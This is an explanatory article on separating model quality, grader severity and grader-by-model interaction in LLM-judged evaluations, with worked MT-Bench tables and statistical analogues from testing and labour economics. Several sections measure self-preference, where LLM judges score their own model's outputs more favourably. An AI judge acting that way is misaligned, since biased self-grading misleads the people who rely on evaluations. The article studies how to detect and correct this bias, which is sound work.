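# Grader, model and grader-by-model interaction variance in AI evaluations

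## What a graded score contains

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of items (questions, prompts or scenarios) and scores its outputs. A computer can score an item that has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests. Essays, summaries and conversations with a distressed user have no answer key, so a grader has to read each output and decide how good it is. The grader may be a person, such as a paid annotator or a physician, or a second large language model that receives the output together with scoring instructions. Researchers call such a model an LLM judge or an autograder. LLM judges can read far more text than a human team could, but *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes their reliability as mixed and warns of systematic biases.

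A grader's score depends on the quality of the model, the strictness of the grader, and how that grader responds to that model in particular. People who consult a leaderboard usually want to know only the model's quality. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) illustrates the same problem with competitive diving, where judges differ in severity and the aim is to find the most skilled diver regardless of which judges rated which dives.

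### Scores and preferences

In pointwise grading, the grader sees one output and gives it a number. Under a typical judge prompt, printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and give a single integer from 0 to 100. In pairwise grading, the grader compares two outputs for the same item and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pairwise grading with collecting preferences, and pointwise grading with uses that need an absolute score, such as marking a student's work against a rubric.

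Pointwise and pairwise grading can both produce a table with one row per evaluated model and one column per grader. With pointwise grading, each cell holds the grader's average score for that model over all items. With pairwise grading, each cell can hold the share of comparisons the model won against a common opponent.

### The parts of a cell

The smallest useful table has two models and two graders. Suppose grader A gives model A an 8 and model B a 6, while grader B gives both models a 6.

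| | Grader A | Grader B | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Grader mean | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

The grand mean of the four cells is 6.5. Model A averages half a point above it and model B half a point below. Grader A is lenient by half a point, and grader B is severe by the same amount. Severity is measured only relative to the other graders in the table.

If quality and severity were the whole story, each cell would equal the grand mean plus the model's effect plus the grader's effect. For grader A and model A that sum is 6.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 7.5. The actual score is 8, which leaves 0.5 unexplained. This remainder is the grader-by-model interaction. The general recipe is

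interaction = cell − model mean − grader mean + grand mean.

The grader-by-model interaction term is +0.5 when grader A scores model A or grader B scores model B, and −0.5 when grader A scores model B or grader B scores model A. The terms sum to zero for each grader and for each model.

The same interaction can also be described as a difference of differences. Grader A scores model A two points higher than model B, and grader B scores the two models equally, so the gap between the models differs by 2 points from one grader to the other. In a two-by-two table, this difference is always four times the size of the interaction term.

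Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995) insist on defining an interaction as what remains after subtracting the overall mean and the separate effects of grader and model, because researchers often plot the raw cell means and call the pattern an interaction. Raw cell means still include those effects, so a grader's high score for its favourite model may only mean that the model is good or that the grader is generous to all models.

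The remainders also need careful interpretation. Grader B has a remainder of +0.5 for model B, although it gave both models the same score. The remainder is positive because that score is above the 5.5 predicted from the table's averages, so it isn't evidence that grader B favors model B. *Understanding Data When Interactions Are Present or Hypothesized* warns in its abstract that reading such residuals on their own can lead to nonsensical conclusions.

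### Why severity cancels and interaction does not

If grader B becomes one point harsher and gives both models a 5, the model means fall to 6.5 and 5.5, and model A still leads by one point. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every model's score changes the level of the scores but not the differences between models, provided the same graders score every model. A grader's severity therefore matters when scores are compared with a pass mark or a safety threshold, but it does not affect the ranking.

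Interaction can't be avoided in the same way. An evaluation that uses only grader A will show a two-point lead for model A, while one that uses only grader B will show a tie. Had grader B given model B a 7, the two graders would rank the models in opposite orders. Correcting for severity could not reconcile them, because subtracting a constant from all of a grader's scores doesn't change their order. Averaging over both graders removes the interaction terms from the model means, but only in the sense that it defines a model's standing as its average over those two graders, and a different pair might produce a different order.

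In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), scores varied about as much across judges as across the models being evaluated. Eleven open-weight vision-language models answered questions about images, and all eleven then graded every conversation. The average share of answers accepted as correct ranged from .404 for the strictest judge to .720 for the most lenient. Averaged over all judges, the share ranged from .334 for the lowest-scoring model to .629 for the highest.

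Judges can differ this much in severity and still rank models in nearly the same order. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, three LLM judges gave mean scores of 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38 to the same 1,602 runs, yet their rankings of the nine models had a Kendall's W of 0.955, where 1 means identical rankings. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), judges agreed much less about the order of models on the conversational benchmark MT-Bench, where three different models came first depending on which of five judges graded them.

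Pairwise grading removes the effect of severity, because a harsh grader still has to pick a winner. Grader-by-model interaction can remain, because a grader may still favour one model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how much remains. Four LLM judges compared each of 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items. Among the 11 systems with complete data, real differences between systems produced about 70 times as much variance as the interaction. Under a generic pointwise rubric from 0 to 5, the two variances were similar in size.

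The systems in that comparison varied widely in quality, which inflates the ratio. Without the models from 2023, the ratio was roughly 21 for one order of presentation and 37 for the other. Pairwise grading also introduced a position bias that pointwise grading lacks. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its output first rather than second. This advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a constant and need to show each pair in both orders.

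### Which grader is off

The two-by-two table cannot show whether grader A overrates model A, because at least four accounts reproduce it exactly, each with only one distorted cell. The models may be equally good and the graders equally strict, with grader A scoring model A two points too high. Model A could instead be two points better, with grader B failing to see it. Grader A could also be two points more lenient than grader B but unfairly hard on model B. Or grader A could be lenient and model A better, with grader B too kind to model B. Calculating the interaction does not distinguish among these accounts, because it spreads the discrepancy evenly, half a point to each cell.

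More graders help a little. *K-Bench* notes that a disagreement between two graders is "symmetric and unresolvable", whereas a third grader shows which one differs from the others. In that benchmark, it was GPT-5.6 Sol, the strictest grader. But the majority may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues compare each grader with the average of their panel, and they note that a bias shared by all the graders becomes part of that average, so the comparison can't reveal it. To decide which grader is right, an evaluator needs a reference score, which is a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as an expert's rating or a checkable answer.

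Some interaction arises without favouritism, because one grader spreads scores more widely than another. A positive interaction that remains after removing these differences is an affinity. The most studied affinity is self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own outputs.

### Crossed and incomplete designs

Severity cancels only in a crossed design, in which every grader scores every model on every item. Many evaluations lack one. For example, a team may add a new model to a leaderboard a year later, when the original judge is no longer available, and grade it with a different one. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, explains that a researcher who switches judges in this way cannot separate "my model is stronger" from "my judge is more lenient". Differences in leniency among its five judges shifted estimated ability by up to 0.36 logits,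 where a logit is the logarithm of the odds and the unit for both ability and severity. Estimating each judge's severity from common data and subtracting it reduced the bias to 0.06 logits or less. This correction works only for those five judges, because no other judge's severity has been estimated.

Incomplete designs can still work if the gradings overlap enough. Linacre and colleagues analysed an examination for histotechnologists in which each of 287 examinees performed 15 tasks, split among three judges who rated five each. The organisers rotated the combinations of judges so that chains of common examinees and tasks linked all 15 judges. After adjustment for judge severity, two examinees with raw scores of 25 and 33 out of 45 had nearly equal measures, 0.43 and 0.41 logits, so the eight-point gap in their raw scores came from which judges they were assigned.

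The links can be sparse. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) compares a complete plan, in which 12 judges each rate three essays from each of 32 people (1,152 ratings), with a minimal plan, in which only one judge rates each essay (96 ratings). The minimal plan still puts everyone on one scale, but much less precisely. If the links are missing, no amount of data helps. For example, if one LLM judge grades all of one company's models and another grades all of a rival's, higher scores for the rival could mean better models or a more lenient judge, and the analyst can only assume which.

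A sparse plan also estimates a grader's severity from some models and applies that estimate to the rest. This assumes that the grader is equally severe towards all models, meaning that there is no grader-by-model interaction. The plan's precision does not show whether this assumption holds. To test it, an evaluator needs scores from many combinations of graders and models.

### Replicates

Even a crossed table can mislead if each cell holds a single score, because the remainder then contains both the interaction and the grader's random noise, and no calculation can separate them. Grader A's 8 for model A might have been a 6 on another run, and then the interaction would vanish. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* makes the same point about models and items, where a single trial can't distinguish a model's idiosyncratic strength from a lucky guess. The remedy is replicates,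 in which the same grader scores the same output again under the same settings. The output stays the same because a fresh answer from the evaluated model would add the model's own variability to the grader's.

When each grader scores many items from each model, the analyst can estimate a grader's tilt toward one model even from single gradings, because the tilt recurs across items and stands out against the scatter between them. Single gradings still can't separate noise from a reaction specific to one model, one grader and one item. Anand writes a score as the sum of a grand mean, effects for the system, the item and the judge, an interaction for each pair, an interaction for all three, and replicate noise. To separate the last two terms, Anand ran every grading three times. At first, 99.8% of the replicate cells held byte-identical copies, because the service that relayed the requests had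 stored the judges' earlier replies and returned those. An analyst who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

The amount of noise depends on the judge and the task. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its gradings ten times. For a single output, the standard deviation between three judges was two to four times that within one judge, so most of their disagreement was systematic. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 50 repetitions and two small OpenAI models as judges. Measurement error made up about 23% of the variance in scores for GPT-4.1 mini and 42% for GPT-4o mini. With a judge as noisy as GPT-4o mini, a good part of any single-run interaction table would be noise.

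### These graders, or graders like these

An analyst also has to decide whether to treat the graders in the table as fixed or random effects. With fixed effects, the conclusions apply only to these graders. Zhu and colleagues take this approach, giving each judge a constant offset from the panel's average and trying to recover the score that this panel would give. Random effects treat the graders as a sample from a larger population, which lets the analyst ask how scores would hold up with other graders of the same kind. The analyst then estimates how much such graders vary, as well as the effect of each one. Dubois and colleagues model individual graders as draws from one of two distributions, one for humans and one for autograders, so the estimate for a grader with few scores also uses information from the rest of its group.

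Treating graders as random or fixed effects changes how the interaction between graders and graded items is counted. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated data in which three language models grade 120 letters by learners of English. If the graders are random effects, their disagreements about particular letters count as error, and the reliability coefficient for the planned design is .93. If they are fixed effects, the same disagreements count as part of what the panel measures, and the coefficient rises to .98. The higher figure is legitimate, but it applies only to this panel's scores.

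Treating graders as random effects supports claims about graders beyond those in the study, but with less certainty. Kishore estimated the variance in severity from three graders at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Modeling graders as random effects also does not make a small convenience sample representative of a wider population.

### Where the methods come from

The tools for this separation come from three traditions. One is analysis of variance, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s. It splits the variation in a table into parts for rows, columns and what remains. The two-way calculation above is a simple example.

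Researchers in educational testing turned that calculation into a theory of measurement called generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam largely completed its basic form in technical reports of 1960 and 1961, according to Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*. Test designers use the theory to estimate variance components, the amounts of variance due to each source, and then use those estimates to plan how many items and graders a test needs.

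The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch began Rasch measurement in the same years, aiming to define a person's ability and a question's difficulty together on one scale. Later work extended his model from right-or-wrong answers to partial credit, and Linacre and colleagues added a term for the judge's severity. Bayesian models such as the one in *Skewed Score* also treat scores as ordered categories, and they give a full range of uncertainty for each effect.

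## Splitting a grading table with two-way fixed effects

The two-by-two calculation works for a table of any size. Each cell is the sum of four parts:

score = grand mean + model effect + grader effect + interaction.

Model and grader effects are again differences from the grand mean, so a grader effect is positive for a lenient grader and negative for a severe one. Economists use the term "two-way fixed-effects model" for an equation with one constant for each row and one for each column.

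The equation needs constraints because five models and five graders give only 25 cells, while the right-hand side has 36 unknowns (the grand mean, five model effects, five grader effects and 25 interactions). For example, raising every model effect by a point and lowering every grader effect by a point leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The usual constraints are that the model effects sum to zero, the grader effects sum to zero, and the interactions sum to zero within every row and every column. These leave 1 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 25 free numbers, so there is exactly one solution, in which each interaction is again cell − model mean − grader mean + grand mean. Statisticians call this calculation double-centring because it makes every row and every column average zero.

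Items that suit one model better than another do not bias the interactions estimated by double-centring. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) proves a version of this with languages in place of models, for LLM judges that score the same tasks in eight languages. If every judge gives a task unusually low scores in Swahili, the effect cancels. However, double-centring cannot separate a judge's reaction to particular tasks in a language from its general tendency to favour that language.

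### The MT-Bench table

Zhu and colleagues had five models answer MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions. Each model then graded all the answers, including its own, from 1 to 10. The paper gives the average grade for each pair of model and grader. The decomposition below is calculated from those averages and is not in the paper.

| Evaluated model | Gemini judge | GPT judge | Claude judge | Llama judge | Qwen judge | Model mean |
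|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 8.20 | 8.68 | 8.98 | 8.02 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.71 | 8.67 | 8.49 | 8.81 | 7.91 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.62 | 7.91 | 8.52 | 9.06 | 7.96 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.58 | 6.90 | 7.26 | 8.71 | 7.87 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.16 | 6.09 | 5.99 | 8.39 | 8.02 | 7.13 |
| Judge mean | 8.99 | 7.55 | 7.79 | 8.79 | 7.96 | 8.22 |

For the GPT judge's score of its own model, the interaction is 8.670 − 8.718 − 7.554 + 8.216 = +0.614. The same calculation for all 25 cells gives the following table, with each judge's interaction for its own model in bold.

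| Evaluated model | Gemini judge | GPT judge | Claude judge | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | **+0.35** | +0.11 | +0.36 | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.22 | **+0.61** | +0.20 | −0.48 | −0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | −0.04 | **+0.33** | −0.13 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.06 | −0.30 | −0.18 | **+0.27** | +0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.74 | −0.38 | −0.71 | +0.69 | **+1.15** |

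Summed over the 25 cells, the squared model effects come to 10.0, the squared judge effects to 8.1 and the squared interactions to 5.2. In a complete table these sums add up exactly to the total squared deviation from the grand mean, here 23.3, so models account for about 43% of it, judges for 35% and interaction for 22%. The shares depend heavily on which models are in the table. Qwen 2.5 7B, by far the weakest of the five, accounts for nearly three fifths of both the model sum and the interaction sum.

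All five judges have a positive interaction with their own model, and sampling error is unlikely to explain this. The 95% intervals for single cells extend about 0.15 points either way on average. Mahmood and colleagues show that if errors are independent and equally large, the variance of an estimated interaction is (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/k) times the variance of a cell, where m and k are the numbers of rows and columns. For a five-by-five table the factor is 0.64, which gives a margin of about 0.13 points. The smallest own-model interaction, Llama's +0.27, is about twice that margin. The margin is only a rough guide, because all the judges graded the same answers and their errors are not independent.

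A positive interaction doesn't prove favouritism. The Llama judge's largest interaction is with Qwen 2.5 7B, and the Claude judge's is, narrowly, with Gemini 3 Flash. The Qwen judge barely distinguishes between the models, with averages from 7.87 to 8.02. A judge that gave every model the same score would have an interaction of +1.09 with Qwen 2.5 7B, because that model is 1.09 points below average in the rest of the table. Most of the Qwen judge's +1.15 could therefore come from how it uses the scale, so the interactions need a correction for slopes.

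### Three contrasts for self-preference

Researchers often want one number for how much a judge favours its own model. At least three such measures are in use, and the example of the GPT judge shows why they can lead to opposite conclusions.

The simplest contrast compares a judge's score for its own model with its scores for the others. The GPT judge gave GPT-5.2 an average of 8.67 and the other four models an average of 7.28, a gap of +1.40. But the rest of the panel also rated GPT-5.2 as one of the better models, and the gap includes that difference in quality. In the fixed-effects model, the gap equals 5/4 × (model effect + interaction), or 5/4 × (0.502 + 0.614). The factor is 5/4 because the average for the other models excludes GPT-5.2.

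Another contrast keeps the evaluated model fixed and compares judges. The other four judges gave GPT-5.2 an average of 8.73, and the GPT judge scored its own model 0.06 points lower. This contrast removes the model's quality but includes the judge's severity. It equals 5/4 × (grader effect + interaction), or 5/4 × (−0.662 + 0.614), so the GPT judge's general severity almost exactly offsets its tilt towards GPT-5.2.

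A double difference removes both the grader effect and the model effect. The GPT judge scored its own model 1.40 points above the others, while the panel as a whole scored it 0.63 points above them. The difference, +0.77, is 5/4 of the interaction term. Some analysts may prefer to leave the GPT judge out of the panel's averages so that it is not compared partly with itself. The double difference then becomes +0.96, or 25/16 of the interaction term. Both figures measure the same interaction on different scales, so an evaluator who reports one has to state the formula.

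| Judge | Own model minus its scores for other models | Own model minus other judges' scores for it | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +1.11 | +1.41 | +0.44 |
| GPT | +1.40 | −0.06 | +0.77 |
| Claude | +0.92 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama | −0.10 | +1.06 | +0.34 |
| Qwen | +0.08 | +1.11 | +1.44 |

The simplest contrast shows the most self-preference in the GPT judge and hardly any in the Qwen judge. Compared with the scores other judges give each model, Gemini scores itself most generously, while GPT and Claude score themselves slightly low. The double difference shows the most self-preference in Qwen, followed by GPT.

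The same issue affects the judge biases that Zhu and colleagues plot, which are each judge's score for a model minus the panel's average for that model. The Claude judge is 0.43 points stricter than the panel overall, so its bias of −0.23 on GPT-5.2 includes that general strictness. Subtracting the strictness leaves an interaction of +0.20 with GPT-5.2, even though the original figure could look like a mild bias against a rival.

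Other grading tables contain both kinds of error. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and judge one another's answers without seeing who wrote them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the outside judges did. Yet it ranked its own answer above the competing answer in 93.7% of comparisons. The score difference partly reflects Terra's severity, and the win rate partly reflects the quality of its answers, which the panel as a whole ranked second best. Ansari and colleagues prefer to compare ranks across judges. Every judge must assign the same ranks, from first to eighth, which removes differences in overall severity. Comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer also removes the effect of its quality. On this measure, Terra placed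 its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the outside judges did.

In *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of support for people in crisis, severity had the opposite effect. Three LLM judges scored 25 models, and one judge, Llama 4 Maverick, gave its own model much higher scores than the other judges did. Fitting additive effects for judges and models showed that Maverick was lenient towards all the models, by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its interaction with its own model was −0.009, smaller in size than the typical residual of 0.016, so the raw gap was not evidence of self-preference.

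Pairwise grading removes severity, so comparing judges on the same model is enough to isolate the interaction. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open-weight models, and each judge split one point between two candidates. Every judge's average was therefore 0.5, and all the judge effects were zero. With four families, the contrast within a judge's own scores equals 4/3 × (model effect + interaction), while the contrast between judges equals 4/3 × interaction. The within-judge contrast correlated at 0.95 with the families' estimated strength. It made the Qwen judge look strongly biased towards its own family (+0.160) and the Yi judge unbiased (−0.004). Comparing judges on the same candidates gave +0.076 for both, because it removed the effect of Qwen's strong answers and Yi's weak ones.

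Psychologists ran into this problem when studying self-enhancement in people. According to Kwan, John and colleagues (2004), one school defined self-enhancement as seeing oneself more positively than one sees others, and another as seeing oneself more positively than one is seen by others. They attribute a long debate to people not recognising that these are different measures. According to *This Examined Life*, someone who meets the first definition may really have an exceptional personality, and someone who meets the second may see everybody positively. Kwan and colleagues proposed splitting a self-rating into a perceiver effect, a target effect and a unique self-perception, which correspond to the grader effect, the model effect and the own-model interaction.

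### Tables with gaps

When some cells are empty, row and column means no longer separate model effects from grader effects. If a severe judge graded only the best models, those models' averages would be too low and the judge would look more lenient than it is. The analyst then has to estimate the model and grader effects together, usually by least squares, which picks the effects that minimize the sum of squared errors in the observed cells.

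Labour economists have the most experience with such tables. *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis, 1999) followed over a million French workers at more than half a million firms. A firm may have high average wages because it pays generously or because it employs workers who would earn well anywhere. To separate these explanations, the paper split each worker's pay into parts for the person, the firm and measured characteristics such as education, plus a remainder. Nearly all the cells in a table of workers by firms are empty, since most people work for only a few firms. Workers who change jobs still allow firms to be compared, because the change in their wages shows the difference between the two firms.

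In a grading table, the evaluated models correspond to workers and the graders to firms. Two graders' severity can be compared if both have scored the same model, or if a third grader shares models with each of them. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, describe a procedure for finding which comparisons are possible. In grading, it starts with one model and adds every grader who scored it, then every other model those graders scored, and so on until there is nothing new to add. The graders and models collected this way form a connected set, and they can be compared with one another but not with anything outside the set.

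A comparison can be inaccurate even when the table is connected. Suppose that, in the MT-Bench table, the Llama judge had graded only Gemini 3 Flash (8.98) and Llama 3.3 70B (8.71), while the Qwen judge had graded only Llama 3.3 70B (7.87) and Qwen 2.5 7B (8.02). Based on their scores for Llama 3.3 70B, the Llama judge looks 0.84 points more lenient. Adding this to the Qwen judge's 8.02 gives Qwen 2.5 7B an adjusted score of 8.86, only 0.12 behind Gemini 3 Flash. In the complete table, the gap is 1.62. If the Claude judge had graded the first pair of models and the Gemini judge the second, the estimated gap would have been 2.84.

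Each of these designs links all its models and graders, and each cell averages 80 questions. The estimates differ so much because estimating from a sparse design requires assuming that there is no grader-by-model interaction, and these graders have large interactions with the models. More questions would not help, because the same interactions would remain.

The wage model makes the corresponding assumption that a firm pays the same premium to everyone. Economists call an exception for a particular worker at a particular firm a match effect, which corresponds to a grader-by-model interaction. Bonhomme and colleagues report mixed evidence on how well the assumption holds. In Swedish data, an additive model approximated the variance of log wages reasonably well, although there was also evidence of interactions. Other studies found that firm premiums differ between men and women and between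 racial groups. The wage evidence doesn't establish how well additivity holds for LLM judges, and in the MT-Bench table it holds poorly.

### Why noise inflates the effects

Even when additivity holds, graders appear to differ more than they do in a sparse table. Each estimated grader effect is the true effect plus an error. Even if the errors average to zero across many graders, the variance of the estimated effects is roughly the true variance plus the variance of the errors. Adding graders does not fix this if each new grader also has only a few gradings. Economists call the problem limited-mobility bias because it is worst when few workers move between firms.

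The same errors also push the estimated covariance between grader and model effects downwards. If a grader's estimated leniency is too high, the adjusted scores of the models that grader scored will be too low, so errors in the two sets of effects tend to have opposite signs. An evaluator might then conclude that lenient graders happened to receive weak models, even though the assignment was random.

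The distortion can be large in wage data. In Bonhomme and colleagues' estimates for five countries, correcting for noise reduced the share of wage variance explained by differences between firms from 12–24% to 5–17%. The covariance between worker and firm effects was negative in three of the countries before the correction and positive in all five after it.

Noise adds little to the interaction in the MT-Bench table because every cell averages 80 questions. Based on the published intervals, it accounts for roughly 0.1 of the interaction sum of squares of 5.2. With eight questions per cell, it would contribute about ten times as much, around a fifth of the present total, and an evaluator could mistake it for judges favouring particular models.

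Bonhomme and colleagues recommend deleting some of the links at random and checking whether the estimate changes. In a German study that did this, the correlation between worker and firm effects was clearly positive in the full sample and low or even negative in the samples with the fewest links. An evaluator can do the same by deleting gradings at random. If the estimated spread in severity grows with more deletions, the original estimate was probably already too large.

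Formal corrections estimate the noise and subtract it. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) does this by leaving out part of the data at a time, which requires that every firm stays connected when any one worker is removed. In a grading design, this means that no grader should depend on a single model for its link to the others. Leaving out one worker's wage for one year gave a variance of firm effects of 0.0296, whereas leaving out all of a worker's years at the same firm gave 0.0243, as expected if a worker's wages at the same firm share errors. A grader's scores for one model share an interaction in the same way, so an analyst should leave them all out together rather than one question at a time.

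The alternative is to treat the effects as random and shrink their estimates towards the overall average. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) argues that this avoids limited-mobility bias and works with the whole network, including parts connected by a single link. However, shrinkage introduces its own bias because it also pulls the estimates for graders who really are extreme towards the average.

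### What double-centring cannot see

A bias that all the graders share counts as model quality. Suppose all five MT-Bench judges give GPT-5.2 one point too many because of how it formats its answers. Its five cells and its row mean rise by 1, and each judge's mean and the grand mean rise by 0.2. Each of its interactions therefore changes by 1 − 1 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0. The other models' interactions do not change either, so the table looks the same as if GPT-5.2 were really one point better.

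Mahmood and colleagues give the example of judges that all score Swahili five points too low. Double-centring leaves this shared error unchanged. Detecting it requires reference scores, such as the human ratings that *Play Favorites* (2025) uses in a regression.

The interactions that the method does find are relative to the panel. Removing Qwen from the MT-Bench table, both as a judge and as an evaluated model, changes the own-model interactions of the other four even though none of their scores has changed:

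| Judge | With Qwen in the table | Without Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.27 | +0.58 |
| GPT | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Claude | +0.33 | +0.13 |
| Gemini | +0.35 | +0.12 |

When Qwen is removed, Llama goes from the smallest own-model interaction to the largest. The Llama judge is generous to weak models, but the Qwen judge is more so, which made the Llama judge's treatment of its own model look fairly ordinary. Llama is then the weakest model left, and only the Llama judge rates it highly. Total interaction falls from 22% of the sum of squares to 10%, while the judges' share rises from 35% to 58%. A statement such as "the Llama judge favours its own model by 0.27 points" is therefore incomplete without a list of the other judges and models.

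This relativity also limits what an evaluator gains by subtracting the estimated interactions from the scores. In a complete table, the corrected cells contain only model and grader effects, so all the graders must rank the models identically. The subtraction guarantees this agreement, so it is not evidence that the ranking is right. Mahmood and colleagues apply this correction across languages and accordingly treat the increased agreement on held-out tasks only as a test of consistency. They have better evidence from a separate set of 1,500 items in each of seven languages, where the judges' agreement with human preferences rose from 68.7% to 76.6% after correction. They warn against removing interactions that reflect real differences in competence, such as a judge's better command of one language. The same caution applies to a judge that scores one model differently because it catches errors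 the other judges miss.

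## When interaction only reflects how graders use the scale

A grader who gives every output about 8 out of 10, as the Qwen judge nearly did on MT-Bench, appears to favour weak models because the rest of the panel scores those models lower. A grader who spreads scores unusually widely appears to favour strong models.

### A slope for each grader

The additive model assumes that every grader puts the same distance between two models. A more flexible model lets that distance vary:

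score = grader mean + slope × model effect + remainder.

The analyst finds a grader's slope by fitting a least-squares line to the grader's scores against the model effects. A slope of 1 means the grader separates the models as much as the panel does on average, a slope of 2 means twice as much separation, and a slope of 0 means the same score for every model. In a complete table the slopes always average 1, because the model effects are averages over the same graders.

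Subtracting the additive prediction from this equation shows what the interaction contains:

interaction = (slope − 1) × model effect + remainder.

If a grader's slope is 0, the first term is the model effect with its sign reversed. That makes it positive for every below-average model, so only the remainder can be evidence of an affinity between the grader and a particular model.

Plant breeders use the same equation for crop yields. *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme* (Finlay and Wilkinson, 1963) studied 277 varieties of barley over several seasons at three sites in South Australia. It regressed each variety's yield on the average yield of all the varieties at that site in that season. A variety with a slope near zero yields about the same in all conditions, so compared with the other varieties it does well in bad seasons and badly in good ones. The varieties correspond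 to graders, and the growing conditions to evaluated models.

John Tukey's 1949 test for two-way tables checks whether the interaction is proportional to the row effect times the column effect. In a grading table, this means that graders' slopes rise or fall steadily with leniency. That pattern accounts for about 1% of the interaction sum of squares in the MT-Bench table, so the test would find almost nothing there. Gemini and Llama are the two most lenient judges, but Gemini spreads its scores widely while Llama bunches them together. John Mandel's 1961 model is more general and lets slopes vary independently of leniency.

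*A New Analysis of Variance Model for Non-additive Data* (Mandel, 1971) later split the whole interaction into a sum of products, each multiplying one number per row by one number per column. The slope model keeps only one product and uses the model effects as one of its two sets of numbers. Mandel's example was the density of alcohol-water mixtures at six concentrations and seven temperatures. Fitting a separate slope for each concentration left a typical error of 0.00005 density units, and a model with two products reduced it to 0.000006. Slopes can therefore explain most of an interaction and still leave real structure in the remainder.

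### Correcting the MT-Bench table

Fitting slopes to the averages that Zhu and colleagues published gives the following results. The last column comes from a check described below.

| Judge | Slope | Interaction with own model | After slope correction | Own score left out of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.01 | +1.15 | +0.05 | +0.24 |
| Llama | 0.34 | +0.27 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| GPT | 1.43 | +0.61 | +0.40 | +0.59 |
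| Gemini | 1.61 | +0.35 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Claude | 1.63 | +0.33 | +0.08 | +0.11 |

The Qwen judge's mean is 7.96 and its slope is almost zero, so the model predicts a score of 7.97 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The actual score is 8.02, which leaves a remainder of only 0.05.

Differences in slope account for about 93% of the interaction sum of squares. If the interaction were pure noise, they would still account for about a quarter of it on average, because the slopes use 4 of its 16 degrees of freedom. A more flexible fit would account for much more. Mandel simulated tables of random numbers and found that, in a table of this size, the best-fitting single product of a row value and a column value accounted for 64% of the interaction on average.

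Four of the five own-model terms are now smaller than the sampling error of roughly 0.1 points. The GPT judge's own-model term, +0.40, is about four times that error, and its scores for the five models account for two thirds of the remaining sum of squares.

The correction also explains some scores that look harsh. Zhu and colleagues point out that the GPT and Claude judges scored Qwen 2.5 7B more than a point below the panel's average for it. Those judges are stricter than average with every model, and their steep slopes lower the scores of weak models further. Once the fit includes strictness and slope, the GPT judge's score for Qwen is 0.09 points higher than expected and the Claude judge's is 0.03 points lower.

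### How far to trust the correction

The correction may hide some self-preference in the Qwen judge. The judge's slope is flat partly because it gave its own weak model an 8.02. If that score is inflated, it flattens the slope, which in turn makes the score look normal.

One check is to fit each judge's slope without its score for its own model. The Qwen judge's slope then rises to 0.11, the predicted score for Qwen 2.5 7B falls to 7.78, and the remainder grows to +0.24. But this prediction extends the line far beyond the data, because Qwen 2.5 7B is 1.09 points below average and the next-weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, is only 0.35 below. If the errors in the cells are independent, the 95% margin on the +0.24 is nearly 0.4 points, so the Qwen judge may have no self-preference or may overrate its own model by half a point.

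The same check raises the GPT judge's term from +0.40 to +0.59, because its high score for GPT-5.2 had made its slope steeper. Each judge's own scores are also included in the model effects. Using the average of the other four judges instead leaves Qwen's term at +0.24 and raises GPT's to +0.79. The GPT judge's term for GPT-5.2 is positive in every version, but its size depends heavily on the method. Including a judge's own scores matters more here than the equivalent did for Finlay and Wilkinson, because each MT-Bench judge is one of five in the average, while each of their varieties was one of 277.

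Fitting slopes also makes some results less dependent on the panel. Removing Qwen as both judge and model raised the Llama judge's uncorrected own-model interaction from +0.27 to +0.58. With slopes fitted to the smaller table, the Llama judge's interaction is −0.02 and the GPT judge's is +0.34.

In that smaller table, however, leaving out a judge's own score does not work as a check. Without Llama 3.3 70B, the Llama judge's line is fitted to three strong models whose averages differ by less than 0.2 points. The line slopes downwards and predicts a score of 9.97 out of 10 for Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model in the table. Estimating a slope requires models of clearly different quality, and a judge's own model should not be the only weak one.

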